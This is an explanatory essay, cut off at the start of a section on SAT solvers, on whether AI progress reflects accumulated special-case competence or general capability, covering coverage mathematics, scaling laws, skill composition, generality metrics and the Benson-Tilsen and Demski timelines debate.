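# When accumulated special-case competence amounts to general capability

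## The question and the positions on it

Researchers usually measure the progress of an artificial intelligence (AI) system by the share of tasks it can complete. That share can rise for two different reasons, as two multiplication programs illustrate. One program looks up each product in a stored table. The other does long multiplication, the digit-by-digit method taught in school. If the table covers every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, it has 10,000 entries, and both programs score 100% on one- and two-digit numbers. But the table has no entry for 123 × 45, while the other program gets 5,535 by the same steps as before.

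Someone can always enlarge the table. Covering every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 takes a million entries, and each further digit multiplies that by a hundred, while the program for long multiplication stays the same length. Suppose the table's owner adds the products that users request most often each year. An examiner who draws questions from those requests will see the score rise every year, and could easily conclude that the program using the table is learning to multiply.

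Real AI systems fall somewhere between the two programs. The AI researcher François Chollet describes an example in his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, a neural network trained on hundreds of thousands of written-out sums. It becomes very accurate at addition but still makes occasional mistakes. Chollet's explanation is that the network never learns the exact procedure for carrying digits and instead estimates each answer from similar sums in its training data. Such a network can add numbers that were not in its training data, which a table cannot do, but its errors show that it lacks the schoolchild's method.

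The same question arises for AI as a whole. A special case is a class of problems that a system handles because someone built or trained it for that class. The *accumulation hypothesis* is that a system progresses mainly by covering more special cases. The *convergence hypothesis* is that it progresses mainly by acquiring procedures that also work on cases nobody prepared it for. Both definitions include "mainly" because a system may do some of each, and the balance may differ between, say, mathematics and bookkeeping.

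A forecaster needs to distinguish accumulated special-case competence from general capability because they predict different costs. In an invented example, a firm wants AI to do 1,000 kinds of office task, and the first costs $100,000 in data, engineering and testing. Under pure accumulation, every later task costs the same, for a total of $100 million. If each task instead makes the next one 1% cheaper, all 1,000 cost just under $10 million, and the total stays below $10 million however many more are added. At a constant cost, automation reaches profitable tasks first and may never reach rare ones, because preparing for them does not pay, whereas a falling cost eventually makes even rare tasks almost free to add.

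The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to test how AI systems handle unfamiliar problems, made a constant-cost forecast in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It expects automation to follow industry investment, starting in fields where companies can profitably assemble the data, computing power and labour.

A falling cost still does not prove convergence, because special cases can also become cheap to make. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a loop in which a model writes new problems in some field and solves them, a program checks the answers, and developers train the model on the reasoning that succeeded. The loop can run to millions of problems. A company that uses it may cover a new field cheaply and still have a system that fails just outside that field. A forecaster therefore has to look at performance on cases the system was not prepared for, as well as at cost.

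### General methods, general systems and human-level breadth

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "general". A *general method* is a training or search procedure that people can apply to many domains, even if each system it produces works in only one. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's numerical weights to reduce its errors, is a general method. Engineers have used it to train networks that read X-rays and networks that transcribe speech, but neither kind of network can do the other's task. A *general system* is a single finished system that works in many domains without anyone rebuilding or retraining it. One method's successes in many domains show that the method is general, but they leave open whether any of the systems it produced is general.

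Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, drew a related contrast in his 2020 essay series *AGI Safety from First Principles*. He described two routes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the full range of human mental abilities. On the task-based route, developers train systems for each kind of work they want done. Ngo compared this to electricity, which has many uses but needs a separate design for each. On the generalisation-based route, developers train a system to pick up broad cognitive skills that it can apply to new tasks with little or no further training. His examples were the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, which learned to predict the next word of a text and could then do other language tasks, and humans, who can do mathematics even though their ancestors did not evolve by doing it.

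Ngo thought the task-based route would achieve a lot where data are plentiful. He doubted it would produce, for example, an AI chief executive, because nobody can run a company millions of times to generate training data. His two routes are ways developers might proceed, whereas the accumulation and convergence hypotheses are accounts of what progress so far has consisted of. They are connected because a developer who believes in accumulation has to take the task-based route and accept its dependence on plentiful data.

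Generality is different from human-level breadth, since a system could be general and still cover fewer domains than a person, or cover them less well. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, who study the risks of advanced AI, ran into this difficulty in their written exchange *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025). Demski was willing to call the language models of 2025 AGI because he thought they were far more general than all earlier systems, such as chess engines and route planners. Benson-Tilsen objected that half of their argument was about whether current systems were general at all. He also distinguished the finished model from the whole apparatus that produces it, including the training code. He thought the apparatus had somewhat more flexible intelligence than the model, but that its ability to distill human data was not general intelligence.

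### From more tasks to new kinds of task

The worry that successes mislead is older than language models. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and linguist who had worked on machine translation in the 1950s, complained in the 1960s about colleagues who got a computer to do something for the first time and then assumed the remaining steps were only technical. He held that the step from nothing to poor performance is much shorter than the step from poor to good performance. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus adopted this criticism, which became known as the *first-step fallacy*, and compared such researchers to a man who climbs a tree and reports progress towards the moon.

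Pointing out a first-step fallacy undermines a forecast that rests on one set of ideas, but it does not show that the goal is far off. The early enthusiasts for machine translation were right that machines would translate but wrong about how. Computers now translate well enough for everyday use, through statistical and then neural methods that learn from translated text and owe little to the hand-written grammars of the 1950s.

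Benson-Tilsen makes much the same point with an analogy to horse-drawn carriages. An observer who has seen the number of horses pulling a carriage double from one to two to four to eight might predict a carriage that can tow a skyscraper. Vehicles did become vastly more powerful, but people had to invent several other technologies first.

Benson-Tilsen questions an argument he hears from people who expect AGI within a few years. They observe that AI performs many new tasks, though they may grant that it does worse on truly novel ones. They then extend the trend of success on new tasks to conclude that current research will soon produce success on truly novel ones too. He asks what justifies that extension and suggests premises that could fill the gap: the newly solved tasks may themselves have been getting more novel, AI may not need to be creative to help human researchers build a creative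 successor, or current systems may already be creative. Each premise needs its own evidence, and a count of solved tasks doesn't directly support any of them.

When a language model does something impressive, people raise their estimate of how intelligent the model is. Benson-Tilsen argues that they should also conclude that the behaviour "surprisingly turns out to not require as much general intelligence as we thought". He calls this second conclusion the *missing update*.

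A little probability makes the argument exact. Let *g* be an observer's initial probability that a system is general, and *r* the initial probability that a certain exam requires generality, and treat the two as independent. Suppose that the system passes if it is general or if the exam does not require generality, and fails otherwise. The chance of a pass is then *g* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *r*). By Bayes' rule, a pass changes the probability that the system is general to *g* divided by that chance, and the probability that the exam requires generality to *gr* divided by that chance. Here are the results for two observers who both begin 80% sure that the exam requires generality:

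| Initial belief that the system is general | Same belief after a pass | Belief that the exam requires generality, after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 29% |
| 50% | 83% | 67% |

As Benson-Tilsen says, both observers should treat the system's pass as evidence that the exam was easier than it looked and that the system is general. But the observer who began with a low opinion of the system mostly concludes that the exam was easy, while the other mostly concludes that the system is general, so they end up further apart than before. When Demski asked Benson-Tilsen why he postulated a large and difficult missing ingredient, Benson-Tilsen answered that it was fundamentally a matter of priors.

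History gives some reason to take seriously the possibility that an AI's success on an exam should change our view of the exam. *The AI Progress Paradox*, a 2023 blog essay from Second Thoughts, recalls that people once assumed a computer would have to master thinking before it could play chess, since the only known chess players were people. Programmers then built good chess programs with techniques that had little to do with general intelligence. The essay describes GPT-4's success on a school biology exam as a similar surprise. It also argues that many of the tasks on which AI had matched people, such as reading comprehension and writing short pieces of code, needed no background on the particular job and no long process of revision, so a string of such successes was one achievement repeated. Coding agents now work through long jobs in which they test and revise their own output, so AI's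 successes are no longer limited to tasks of that kind, but the essay's advice to ask what a set of solved tasks has in common is still useful.

Benson-Tilsen's prior is low because he thinks general intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas that a computer does not contain by default, just as a pile of steel is not by default a bridge. He sees no strong evidence that researchers already have most of these ideas. He also does not expect models to absorb them from text, because people rarely write down how they think. Mathematicians, for example, publish the finished proof and leave out the false starts and small ideas they dropped. He attributes the recent surge to distilling what humans had already written, a source he thinks is running out.

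### Demski's replies

Demski accepted much of this in 2025. He reported that a language model could teach him textbook category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, without any flaw he could find, but made basic mistakes when he asked it to apply the theory in a slightly new way. Still, he held that models were capable of some novelty. He cited experiments by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues in which a model trained only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed computer function could sometimes write out the function's code, which its training data did not state. If models have a little of this ability, Demski argued, larger models and better training should give them more.

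The experiment did not persuade Benson-Tilsen. He said that a child forms the concept of a chair largely unaided and only later attaches the word to it. In his view, the experiment showed the model attaching a label to elements it already had, and missed the part that matters, which is forming the concept. Demski called this a god-of-the-gaps argument, after the habit of crediting God with whatever science has not yet explained. He said that "creativity" can be defined in many ways, and that it is easy to keep redefining it to cover whatever AI cannot yet do. On a sufficiently literal definition, even a pocket calculator is creative when it multiplies two numbers that nobody has multiplied before. Demski thought that definition absurd, but it shows that whether a system is called creative depends heavily on which extensions of known ideas count as new.

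The complaint about moving lines is fair against any sceptic who names the missing ability only after each success. It is weaker against sceptics who commit in advance, as Benson-Tilsen did when he listed feats he expected language models not to achieve for the next few years, such as producing many new concepts that mathematicians find interesting.

Demski also gave a reply that does not depend on novelty. A participant in an earlier live debate had compared his position to the arcade game whack-a-mole, because he had a plausible fix for each shortcoming of language models but should expect more that nobody had named. Demski answered that the comparison works for AI safety, where the first missed failure of a superintelligent system could kill everyone. In capabilities development, a failed attempt wastes only time and money, so developers are playing whack-a-mole "with infinite retries".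 They also don't have to fix every shortcoming themselves, because if they make AI good enough at programming and AI research, it can help with the rest.

People often conflate the question of whether progress so far has been pure accumulation with the question of whether it will be slow. On this reply, accumulation need not be slow, because one of the accumulated skills may be the skill of adding more. Benson-Tilsen granted that AI would speed up research towards AGI, but thought it unlikely to more than roughly double the pace. In his view, most researchers never have an idea of the kind still missing, and freeing up their time does not produce proportionately more such ideas. He said developers could keep fixing one failure after another and keep getting systems that do more tasks but still do little creative science. Demski thought AI capabilities were easier to advance than that, since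 researchers can try things and see whether they work. He thought the main obstacle had been the labour of turning existing ideas into working programs.

Demski's own estimate fell during the exchange. Benson-Tilsen introduced him as giving about 50% to an AI that rapidly improves itself without limit by 2029, and later challenged him on a figure of 60% by 2030. Near the end, Demski put the chance of an intelligence explosion by 2030 at "something like 30%". He reasoned that the leading companies had found a major new way of training models about once every two years. In 2022 they added training on human ratings of answers, and in 2024 they added reinforcement learning that rewards models for answers a program can verify. At that pace, human researchers would find only one or two more before AI assistants became a large help. On his account, an explosion by 2030 therefore required either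 that one or two such changes were enough, or that larger models alone would suffice before the money for enlarging them ran short, around 2028. Benson-Tilsen, who gave current methods less than 4%, said he could not reconstruct the reasoning behind 30% either.

The fall is weak evidence about AI itself, because Demski had written at the outset that his expectations depended on whom he had talked to most recently, and stretched to decades after conversations with Benson-Tilsen. It does show that a confident forecast can depend heavily on a step the forecaster has not spelled out.

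Some of what the two agreed on is now out of date, including the view that models struggle as soon as a mathematical question goes beyond textbook material. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). The conjecture concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model had no existing solution to copy, so the result supports Demski's claim that models have some novelty and that it would grow. It bears less directly on Benson-Tilsen's demand for new concepts, because a person had already posed the question.

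### Patching failures one at a time

Chollet also uses the image of whack-a-mole, but draws the opposite lesson. In *Deep Learning with Python* he recalls that for some months after its release, ChatGPT said that ten kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weigh the same. It was repeating the answer to a trick question, common on the web, in which both weights are one kilo. Developers later fixed the prompt as a special case. Chollet writes that more than 25,000 people work full time on training data for language models, reviewing failures and supplying better answers. He says that failing prompts "are patched one at a time" while the underlying weakness remains, and that even a patched prompt fails again after a small change.

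The claim rests on a distinction between two kinds of generalisation. *Local generalisation* is the ability to handle inputs that differ from the training data in ways the developers anticipated, such as a photograph of a cat from a new angle. *Extreme generalisation* is the ability to adapt to a situation unlike any encountered before, with little or no new data. Chollet argues that neural networks are capable of only local generalisation, while humans and advanced animals are capable of extreme generalisation. He says a network would need thousands or millions of trial launches to land a rocket on the moon, whereas people worked out the physics and needed only a few.

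The existence of a large correction workforce is weak evidence for this. Teachers also correct pupils one mistake at a time, and some pupils learn the rule behind the corrections. The argument depends on the further claim that the fix does not spread to neighbouring cases. If developers correct the model's answer to the question about steel and feathers, and it then also reads the numbers properly in a question about water and sand, the correction has taught it something general.

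Chollet's position has changed as the models have. The textbook describes a language model as unable to handle anything without a direct equivalent in its training data. In 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* credits the newer reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with some ability to adapt to tasks further from their training. It says they can automate a field only if they already have enough knowledge of it and the field offers an exact way to check answers. On this account, developers still train for specific tasks, but the models now absorb ways of reasoning about a task, whereas earlier models absorbed the task's data. This is accumulation at a higher level, and it is harder to distinguish from convergence because a way of reasoning can carry over to more cases than a stored answer can.

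Chollet also told reporters that a rapid rise in scores on the Foundation's new test of unfamiliar puzzle games would change his mind. Any such rise would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The best systems then scored below 1%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on how the testing software handled the model's memory. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation wrote of "meaningful progress towards generalization" but did not call the model AGI.

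Chollet and Demski both describe developers who find a failure, fix it and move on to the next, but they draw opposite conclusions. Demski thinks this method can work because nothing limits the number of attempts, while Chollet thinks it can never end because a changing world keeps producing situations that no one has prepared for. Which of them is closer to the truth depends partly on whether each fix carries over to other cases, and partly on how many kinds of failure remain and how often users run into them.

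## How cases add up: the mathematics of coverage and combination

If no fix carries over to other cases, it is easy to calculate how often users will run into a system's remaining failures. Suppose requests fall into separate cases, case *i* turns up with probability pᵢ, and the system solves only cases it has seen before. Its *coverage* is then the total probability of the cases it has seen. A case that makes up 3% of requests adds three percentage points of coverage, however hard or easy it is.

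Marcus Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, worked out how such a system improves as it sees more examples. After *n* examples drawn at random, case *i* is still missing with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The chance that the next problem is case *i* and that the system has never seen it is therefore pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Adding this up over all the cases gives the expected failure rate, or unseen share:

unseen share after *n* examples = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

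After *n* examples, the failures come mainly from cases with a probability near 1/*n*. After a thousand examples, for instance, the typical failure is a case that occurs about once in a thousand requests. Very common cases and any single very rare case add almost nothing to the sum, because the system has already seen the common ones and the rare one hardly ever turns up.

The formula requires the probabilities, which developers rarely know. While breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good found a way to estimate the unseen share without them, by dividing the number of cases seen exactly once by *n*. If a helpdesk has logged 10,000 requests and 800 of them are each the only one of their kind, the chance that the next request is of a new kind is about 8%.

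The estimate works because a case seen exactly once appears in one of the *n* positions and in none of the other *n* − 1, which has probability *n*pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(*n*−1) for case *i*. Summing over the cases and dividing by *n* gives Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(*n*−1), which is exactly the expected unseen share after *n* − 1 examples. The estimate assumes that future requests will come from the same mix as past ones.

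Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extend this reasoning to language models in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If 20% of the birthdays in a model's training text appear only once, they expect the model to give false answers about at least 20% of birthdays after its initial training. They chose birthdays because nobody can work out one person's birthday from another's. When the data contain a pattern, as in spelling, a model can get unseen cases right, so the count of single appearances overstates its failures.

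### Why the last failures cost the most

In many kinds of data, a few cases are very common and a great many are rare. Together, the rare cases, known as the *long tail*, can make up a large share of the data. A standard model ranks the cases by frequency and makes the probability of the case at rank *i* proportional to i^−(1+*a*), where *a* > 0. The smaller *a* is, the larger the tail's share.

After seeing *n* examples, the system has probably met every case with a probability well above 1/*n* and few of those well below it. So it knows roughly the *k* most common cases, where k^−(1+*a*) is about 1/*n*, which makes *k* about n^(1/(1+*a*)). The cases beyond rank *k* have a total probability proportional to k^−*a*. Substituting for *k* shows that the unseen share falls roughly as n^(−*a*/(1+*a*)), a result Hutter derived more carefully.

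Take *a* = 1, and suppose the commonest case makes up 1/2 of requests, the next 1/6, the next 1/12, and the case at rank *i* makes up 1/(i(i+1)). These fractions add up to 1. With Hutter's constant, the unseen share after *n* examples is about 0.886/√*n*. The system reaches a failure rate of 1% after about 7,850 examples and 0.1% after about 785,000, so the second figure takes 100 times as much data as the first. Other tails can be much worse:

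| Value of *a* | Unseen share falls as | Data needed to cut failures tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | n^(−2/3) | about 32 times as much |
| 1 | n^(−1/2) | 100 times as much |
| 0.5 | n^(−1/3) | 1,000 times as much |
| 0.1 | n^(−1/11) | 100 billion times as much |

These figures assume that the examples arrive at random. A developer who knows which cases are missing needs far fewer. With the fractions above, the cases beyond rank *k* have a total probability of exactly 1/(k+1), so preparing for the 999 most common cases leaves a failure rate of 0.1%. A system that learns from random examples needs 785,000 of them to reach the same rate, because most of them repeat cases it already knows. This is one reason companies pay people to look for failures and correct them. The method works only as long as people can find the missing cases, which gets harder as those cases get rarer.

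### What a smooth curve can show

Hutter wanted to explain why a neural network's error on new data falls along a smooth curve, close to a power law like those in the table, as developers train it on more data or make it larger. AI companies had measured this regularity, and many researchers have taken it as a sign that larger networks will keep improving. Hutter's system only memorises, yet it produces the same kind of curve. He calls the system "totally unrealistic" as a model of deep learning, but thinks it captures at least one true reason for the regularity.

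*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) develops a similar idea for real networks. It assumes that a network learns separate units, called *quanta*, starting with the most frequently useful. If the usefulness of the *i*-th quantum falls off as i^−(1+*a*), then the avoidable part of the network's error falls as the number of quanta learned to the power −*a*. A network's size limits how many quanta it can hold, so the error falls with size at the same rate. The error falls more slowly with data, with Hutter's exponent of *a*/(1+*a*), because the network can learn a rare quantum only after seeing enough examples of it.

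To test this, they built an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each one, a small network received a string of zeros and ones and had to determine whether the number of ones in three particular positions, which differed between subtasks, was odd or even. The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law, so some came up much more often than others. The network learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, and its performance on each one went rather suddenly from poor to good. Averaged over all 500 subtasks, these jumps produced a smooth power law.

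The evidence from language models is weaker. In the Pythia family of models, the error fell with size at a rate that implies *a* = 0.083, close to the bottom row of the table. The theory predicts that the frequencies of the quanta then fall with a slope of −1.08. Michaud and colleagues looked for quanta by grouping 10,000 of the smallest model's correct predictions by the internal weights they depended on. One group contained predictions of the next number in a numbered sequence. The sizes of the groups fell with a slope of about −1.24, but the uncertainty was at least 0.2. On most words, the models improved at several sizes rather than in one jump, which fits the theory only if several quanta contribute to each word.

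Later work keeps the general idea but changes its details. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the power law of subtasks from more basic assumptions and suggests that networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) notes that the original model usually underestimates how fast the error falls during training.

Accumulation alone would thus produce a smooth power law, so finding one isn't evidence against accumulation. It isn't evidence for accumulation either. A quantum may be a fact or an algorithm, so learning one person's birthday and learning long multiplication each add one quantum. The curve measures how much the added quanta reduce error on the usual mix of problems, but not whether they would work on a different mix.

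A curve that falls suddenly could be more informative. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) analyses artificial data generated by several layers of hidden rules, somewhat like sentences generated by a grammar. The error stays high until the network has enough data to detect the lowest layer of rules, then falls quickly, because knowing that layer makes the others easier to find. But the error on one subtask also fell suddenly in the experiment by Michaud and colleagues, so a sudden fall would suggest a shared procedure only if it happened across many cases at the same time.

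### Four routes from accumulation to generality

A system that began by accumulating special cases could become general in at least four ways: it could cover every case that matters, its skills could combine, a short procedure could replace many stored cases, or it could write new special cases as it needs them.

If the number of cases is finite, the long tail ends. For *m* equally common cases, Hutter's formula gives an unseen share of about e^(−*n*/*m*), which falls much faster than any power law. With 1,000 cases, a system needs about 4,600 examples to reduce its failures to 1% and 6,900 to reach 0.1%. Each further tenfold cut takes another 2,300 examples, whereas the power law with *a* = 1 required a hundred times as much data. When Hutter applied his memorising system to the words of a single book, the failures followed a power law at first and then fell faster as the book's vocabulary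 ran out.

Unlike a finished book, though, most kinds of work keep producing new kinds of cases. If 2% of each month's requests are of kinds that did not exist the month before, a memorising system will fail on at least 2% of requests, however long its list becomes. This is a numerical version of Chollet's argument about a changing world. The argument does not establish the actual percentage, which probably differs a great deal between, say, tax law and arithmetic.

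#### Combining skills

*Composition*, which means solving a new problem by combining skills learned separately, makes coverage grow much faster than the list of skills. A list of 1,000 skills contains about 8.25 × 10¹² different sets of five, and adding one more skill creates another 41 billion. Arora and Goyal (2023) point out in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* that the number of such sets can easily exceed the number of examples in a model's training text. A model that handles even 10% of the sets must then be handling some that were not in its training text.

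A corpus of two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) can be cut into 20 billion passages of 100 tokens each. If each passage uses five skills, the corpus can contain at most 0.24% of the possible five-skill sets, and a corpus ten times larger can contain at most 2.4%.

The count depends on how many skills each passage uses. A passage that uses ten skills contains 252 sets of five, so 20 billion such passages could in principle include 61% of all sets of five. But there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ sets of eight, and the same passages could include fewer than one in 20 million of them. Allowing for how often skills actually occur, *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) reports an estimated 11% chance that five randomly chosen uncommon skills and a topic appear together somewhere in two trillion tokens.

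Counting shows only that if a model succeeds on most sets, it must be combining skills. Arora and Goyal also argue that a language model will learn to combine them. They assume that each passage requires a random selection of skills, and that the model's error keeps falling with size as it has in measurements. Almost every new passage then requires a selection the model hasn't seen, so a model that could handle only familiar selections would make too many mistakes to reach the observed error rates. On their figures, making a model ten times larger halves its avoidable error. The guarantee that held for single skills then holds for pairs and, after another tenfold increase, for sets of four.

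The argument leaves out the case on which the two hypotheses disagree. It applies to new passages from the same sort of text that the model trained on, and Arora and Goyal say that their notion of competence does not cover a change in the kind of text. For unfamiliar work, a model has to pick the right five skills out of a thousand without a similar passage to suggest them. Reliability also falls with every skill added. If a model applies each skill correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all five right only 77% of the time. Experiments, such as the test described in *Skill-Mix* (2023), are needed to find out whether real models combine skills.

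#### Replacing cases with a procedure

Stored cases take up memory, and once there are enough of them, a procedure takes up less. Long multiplication, for example, needs less memory than a large enough multiplication table. Michaud and colleagues similarly argue that memorising the answers to sums in text is very inefficient when the numbers are large enough, so training a network to predict such text favours learning arithmetic.

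*Kolmogorov complexity* is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given set of data. A short program can output data that follow a hidden rule, while random data need a program about as long as the data themselves. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) presents evidence that real datasets are highly compressible and that neural networks tend towards simple solutions. Training can therefore produce a procedure that no one asked for, and when it does, accumulation has turned into convergence in that domain.

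Birthdays can't be learned this way, because no rule connects them. Even where a rule exists, training may not reach it, and the network in Chollet's textbook only estimated its sums. A shorter rule is also not always better. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet gives the example of a program that learns to label points on a line. Its first two examples are −0.75, labeled false, and 0.15, labeled true. The simplest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but the next point, −0.1, turns out to be true. A program that had kept both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right. Keeping details that look useless can prepare a system for a new case.

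#### Writing new special cases

In the same work Chollet distinguishes a *skill program*, which does one task, from the system that produces skill programs. A skill program for one video game may be useless for every other game. If the system can produce a program for each new game soon enough, the combination will seem general to a user, even though every program is a special case. *Schema* (2026) applies this approach, under the name agentic program induction, to the 25 public games of *ARC-AGI-3*, in which a player must discover the rules and the goal by trying things out.

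Whether the writer produces a program soon enough depends on how many examples it needs. If it needs a hundred attempts to produce a working program, it can handle tasks that come up thousands of times but not a task that comes up ten times. The tasks missing from a long list of prepared cases are the rare ones, so the writer adds little unless it can learn from very few examples. It can get some of the examples it needs by inventing practice problems, which, like the developer's targeted list, avoids waiting for rare cases to turn up at random. It then needs a way to choose which problems to invent and to check its answers.

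On this route the programs accumulate, and the original question becomes whether their writer can produce them for kinds of task that nobody prepared it for. Demski's expectation that AI will help to fix its own shortcomings depends on the same ability.

### What full generality would take

A system with unlimited memory would need none of the four routes. The philosopher Ned Block described such a machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* in 1981. It stores every possible conversation that fits into an hour and in which one speaker's answers sound like a sensible person's. At each turn, it finds a stored conversation that begins like the current one and gives the next reply. The machine would pass any one-hour test of conversation, but Block thought it plainly unintelligent and concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour. A published reply, *Behaviorism and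 psychologism*, rejects that conclusion and argues that the problem lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes.

Nobody could build the machine, because its list would be too long. If a conversation has 100 points at which it could continue in ten sensible ways, the list needs 10¹⁰⁰ entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The 2015 blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* summarises a calculation based on the physical limits on storing and sending information. By that calculation, a machine that only memorised answers could pass a test lasting no more than a few seconds. The philosophical argument is therefore weaker against tests of real systems. A model of known size that answers more unrelated questions than it could store must be computing some of the answers, though it may be using many narrow procedures to do so.

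At the opposite extreme, a very short program can solve any problem whose answers a computer can check. The mathematician Leonid Levin described it in 1973. His *universal search* runs all possible programs side by side, gives each program of length *L* bits about 2^−*L* of the computing time, and tests every answer that comes out. It will find a solution if some program can produce one, and it takes at most about 2^*L* times as long as that program alone, including the checking. For a program of 1,000 bits, about the length of an English sentence, the factor is roughly 10³⁰¹. Universal search is therefore useless in practice, but it would rank highest under a definition of generality that ignores time.

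#### No free lunch

The *no-free-lunch theorems* seem to rule out general learning. Four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible answer keys. If a learner sees the first three answers and has to guess the fourth, two keys still fit, one ending in yes and one in no. If all keys are equally likely, every way of guessing is right half the time. In general, no learning method does better than any other when averaged over every possible problem with equal weight.

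Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, use the theorem to argue that a truly general AI is not feasible. They regard humans as specialists too, and point out that the best human chess player is poor by the standard of ordinary chess programs. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that with realistic amounts people can handle only a tiny part of all possible problems.

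The no free lunch theorem holds across the set of all possible problems, but hardly anyone wants to solve most of them. Almost all of the answer keys the theorem covers are random noise, whereas *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* finds that the data people care about are full of patterns. A learner that assumes patterns exist can do well across an enormous range of real problems and do worse only on noise.

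Goldfeder and colleagues also make an argument from limited resources that doesn't depend on the theorem. A system that spreads a fixed amount of effort over more tasks has less for each one, so a specialist should beat it. That follows if the tasks have nothing in common. But if skills combine, or if one procedure serves many tasks, effort spent on one task also helps with others. The accumulation and convergence hypotheses differ on whether this happens.

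The theorem establishes that generality is always relative to some range of problems. Chollet accepts that this is true of human intelligence. People are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but they are worse at finding the longest route than a computer following one of the simplest rules, always going to the farthest point next.

### Two measures of generality

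Chollet's proposal is to measure how efficiently a system acquires skills, and to ignore how many it already has. He defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking account of what the system knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how far the test differed from the training. Simplified, the contribution of each task is:

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

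The three quantities besides skill are measured using Kolmogorov complexity, as fractions of the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough. *Priors* are the fraction that the system's initial state already supplies. *Experience* is the relevant new information received in training. *Generalisation difficulty* is the fraction still missing given both the initial system and the shortest program that is perfect on the training examples. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a difficulty of 0.5. The first, with priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.4, has a ratio of 1. The second, with priors of 0.2 and experience of 0.8, has a ratio of 0.5. A system whose builders supplied the whole solution in advance scores zero, since it had nothing left to generalise.

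No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so anyone who uses the definition needs a substitute. *ARC-AGI-3* counts actions. For each level of a game, it divides the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the AI needed, squares the result, and caps the score at 115%. An AI that takes 40 actions where the person took 20 scores 25%. This measures experience within the game fairly well, but it leaves out most of the priors, including any practice the AI had on similar games during training. A supporter of the accumulation hypothesis would most want to know about those priors.

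In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) measure how evenly a system's successes cover the tasks up to a certain difficulty. Let ψ(*h*) be the share of tasks of difficulty *h* that the system solves. The system's *capability*, Ψ, is the area under the curve of ψ(*h*). *M* is the area under the curve of *h* × ψ(*h*), which is larger when the successes are on harder tasks. The *spread* is √(2*M* − Ψ²), and *generality* is 1 divided by the spread.

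Two hypothetical systems are tested on tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10. System A solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above it. System B solves half of the tasks at every difficulty, perhaps because its developers prepared it for half of the subjects.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 50% | 50% |
| Capability Ψ | 5 | 5 |
| *M* | 12.5 | 25 |
| Spread | √(25 − 25) = 0 | √(50 − 25) = 5 |
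| Generality | infinite | 0.2 |

Users can trust system A with any easy task, but they have to find out which subjects system B can handle. The average doesn't show this difference.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found real examples of this in a test where people and programs had to continue series of letters. They rated the difficulty of each series using Levin's measure, which combines the length of a program that produces the series with the time it takes to run. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most of the 48 people. They solved hard series that followed the kind of pattern they were built for, but failed on easy series that followed other patterns.

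The definition of spread can change which system counts as more general. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, recommend this metric in place of tests of intelligence, but they define spread as the scatter of a system's successes around their average difficulty. On that definition, a system that solves only the tasks between difficulties 9 and 10 has a generality of about 3.5, and system A has about 0.3. The original formula gives the narrow system 0.24 and gives system A a much higher score, as the idea of generality requires.

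Even the original formula does not show how a system achieved its even coverage. A multiplication table for numbers from 0 to 99 solves every problem whose numbers have up to two digits and none with longer numbers. If difficulty is the number of digits, the table's profile has the same shape as system A's, and its generality is infinite even though it is only a list of stored answers.

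## SAT solvers, 1992 to 2026

A measure of coverage doesn't show how a system produces its answers, but researchers can find this out for hand-written programs by reading the code, which contains every technique someone added. SAT solvers make a good test case because their developers first held a competition in 1992 and many of the old programs still run.

A SAT solver receives a formula whose variables can each be true or false. It either finds values that make the formula true or proves that there are none. This is the Boolean satisfiability problem, or SAT. Here is a formula made of three parts, called *clauses*:

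(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c)

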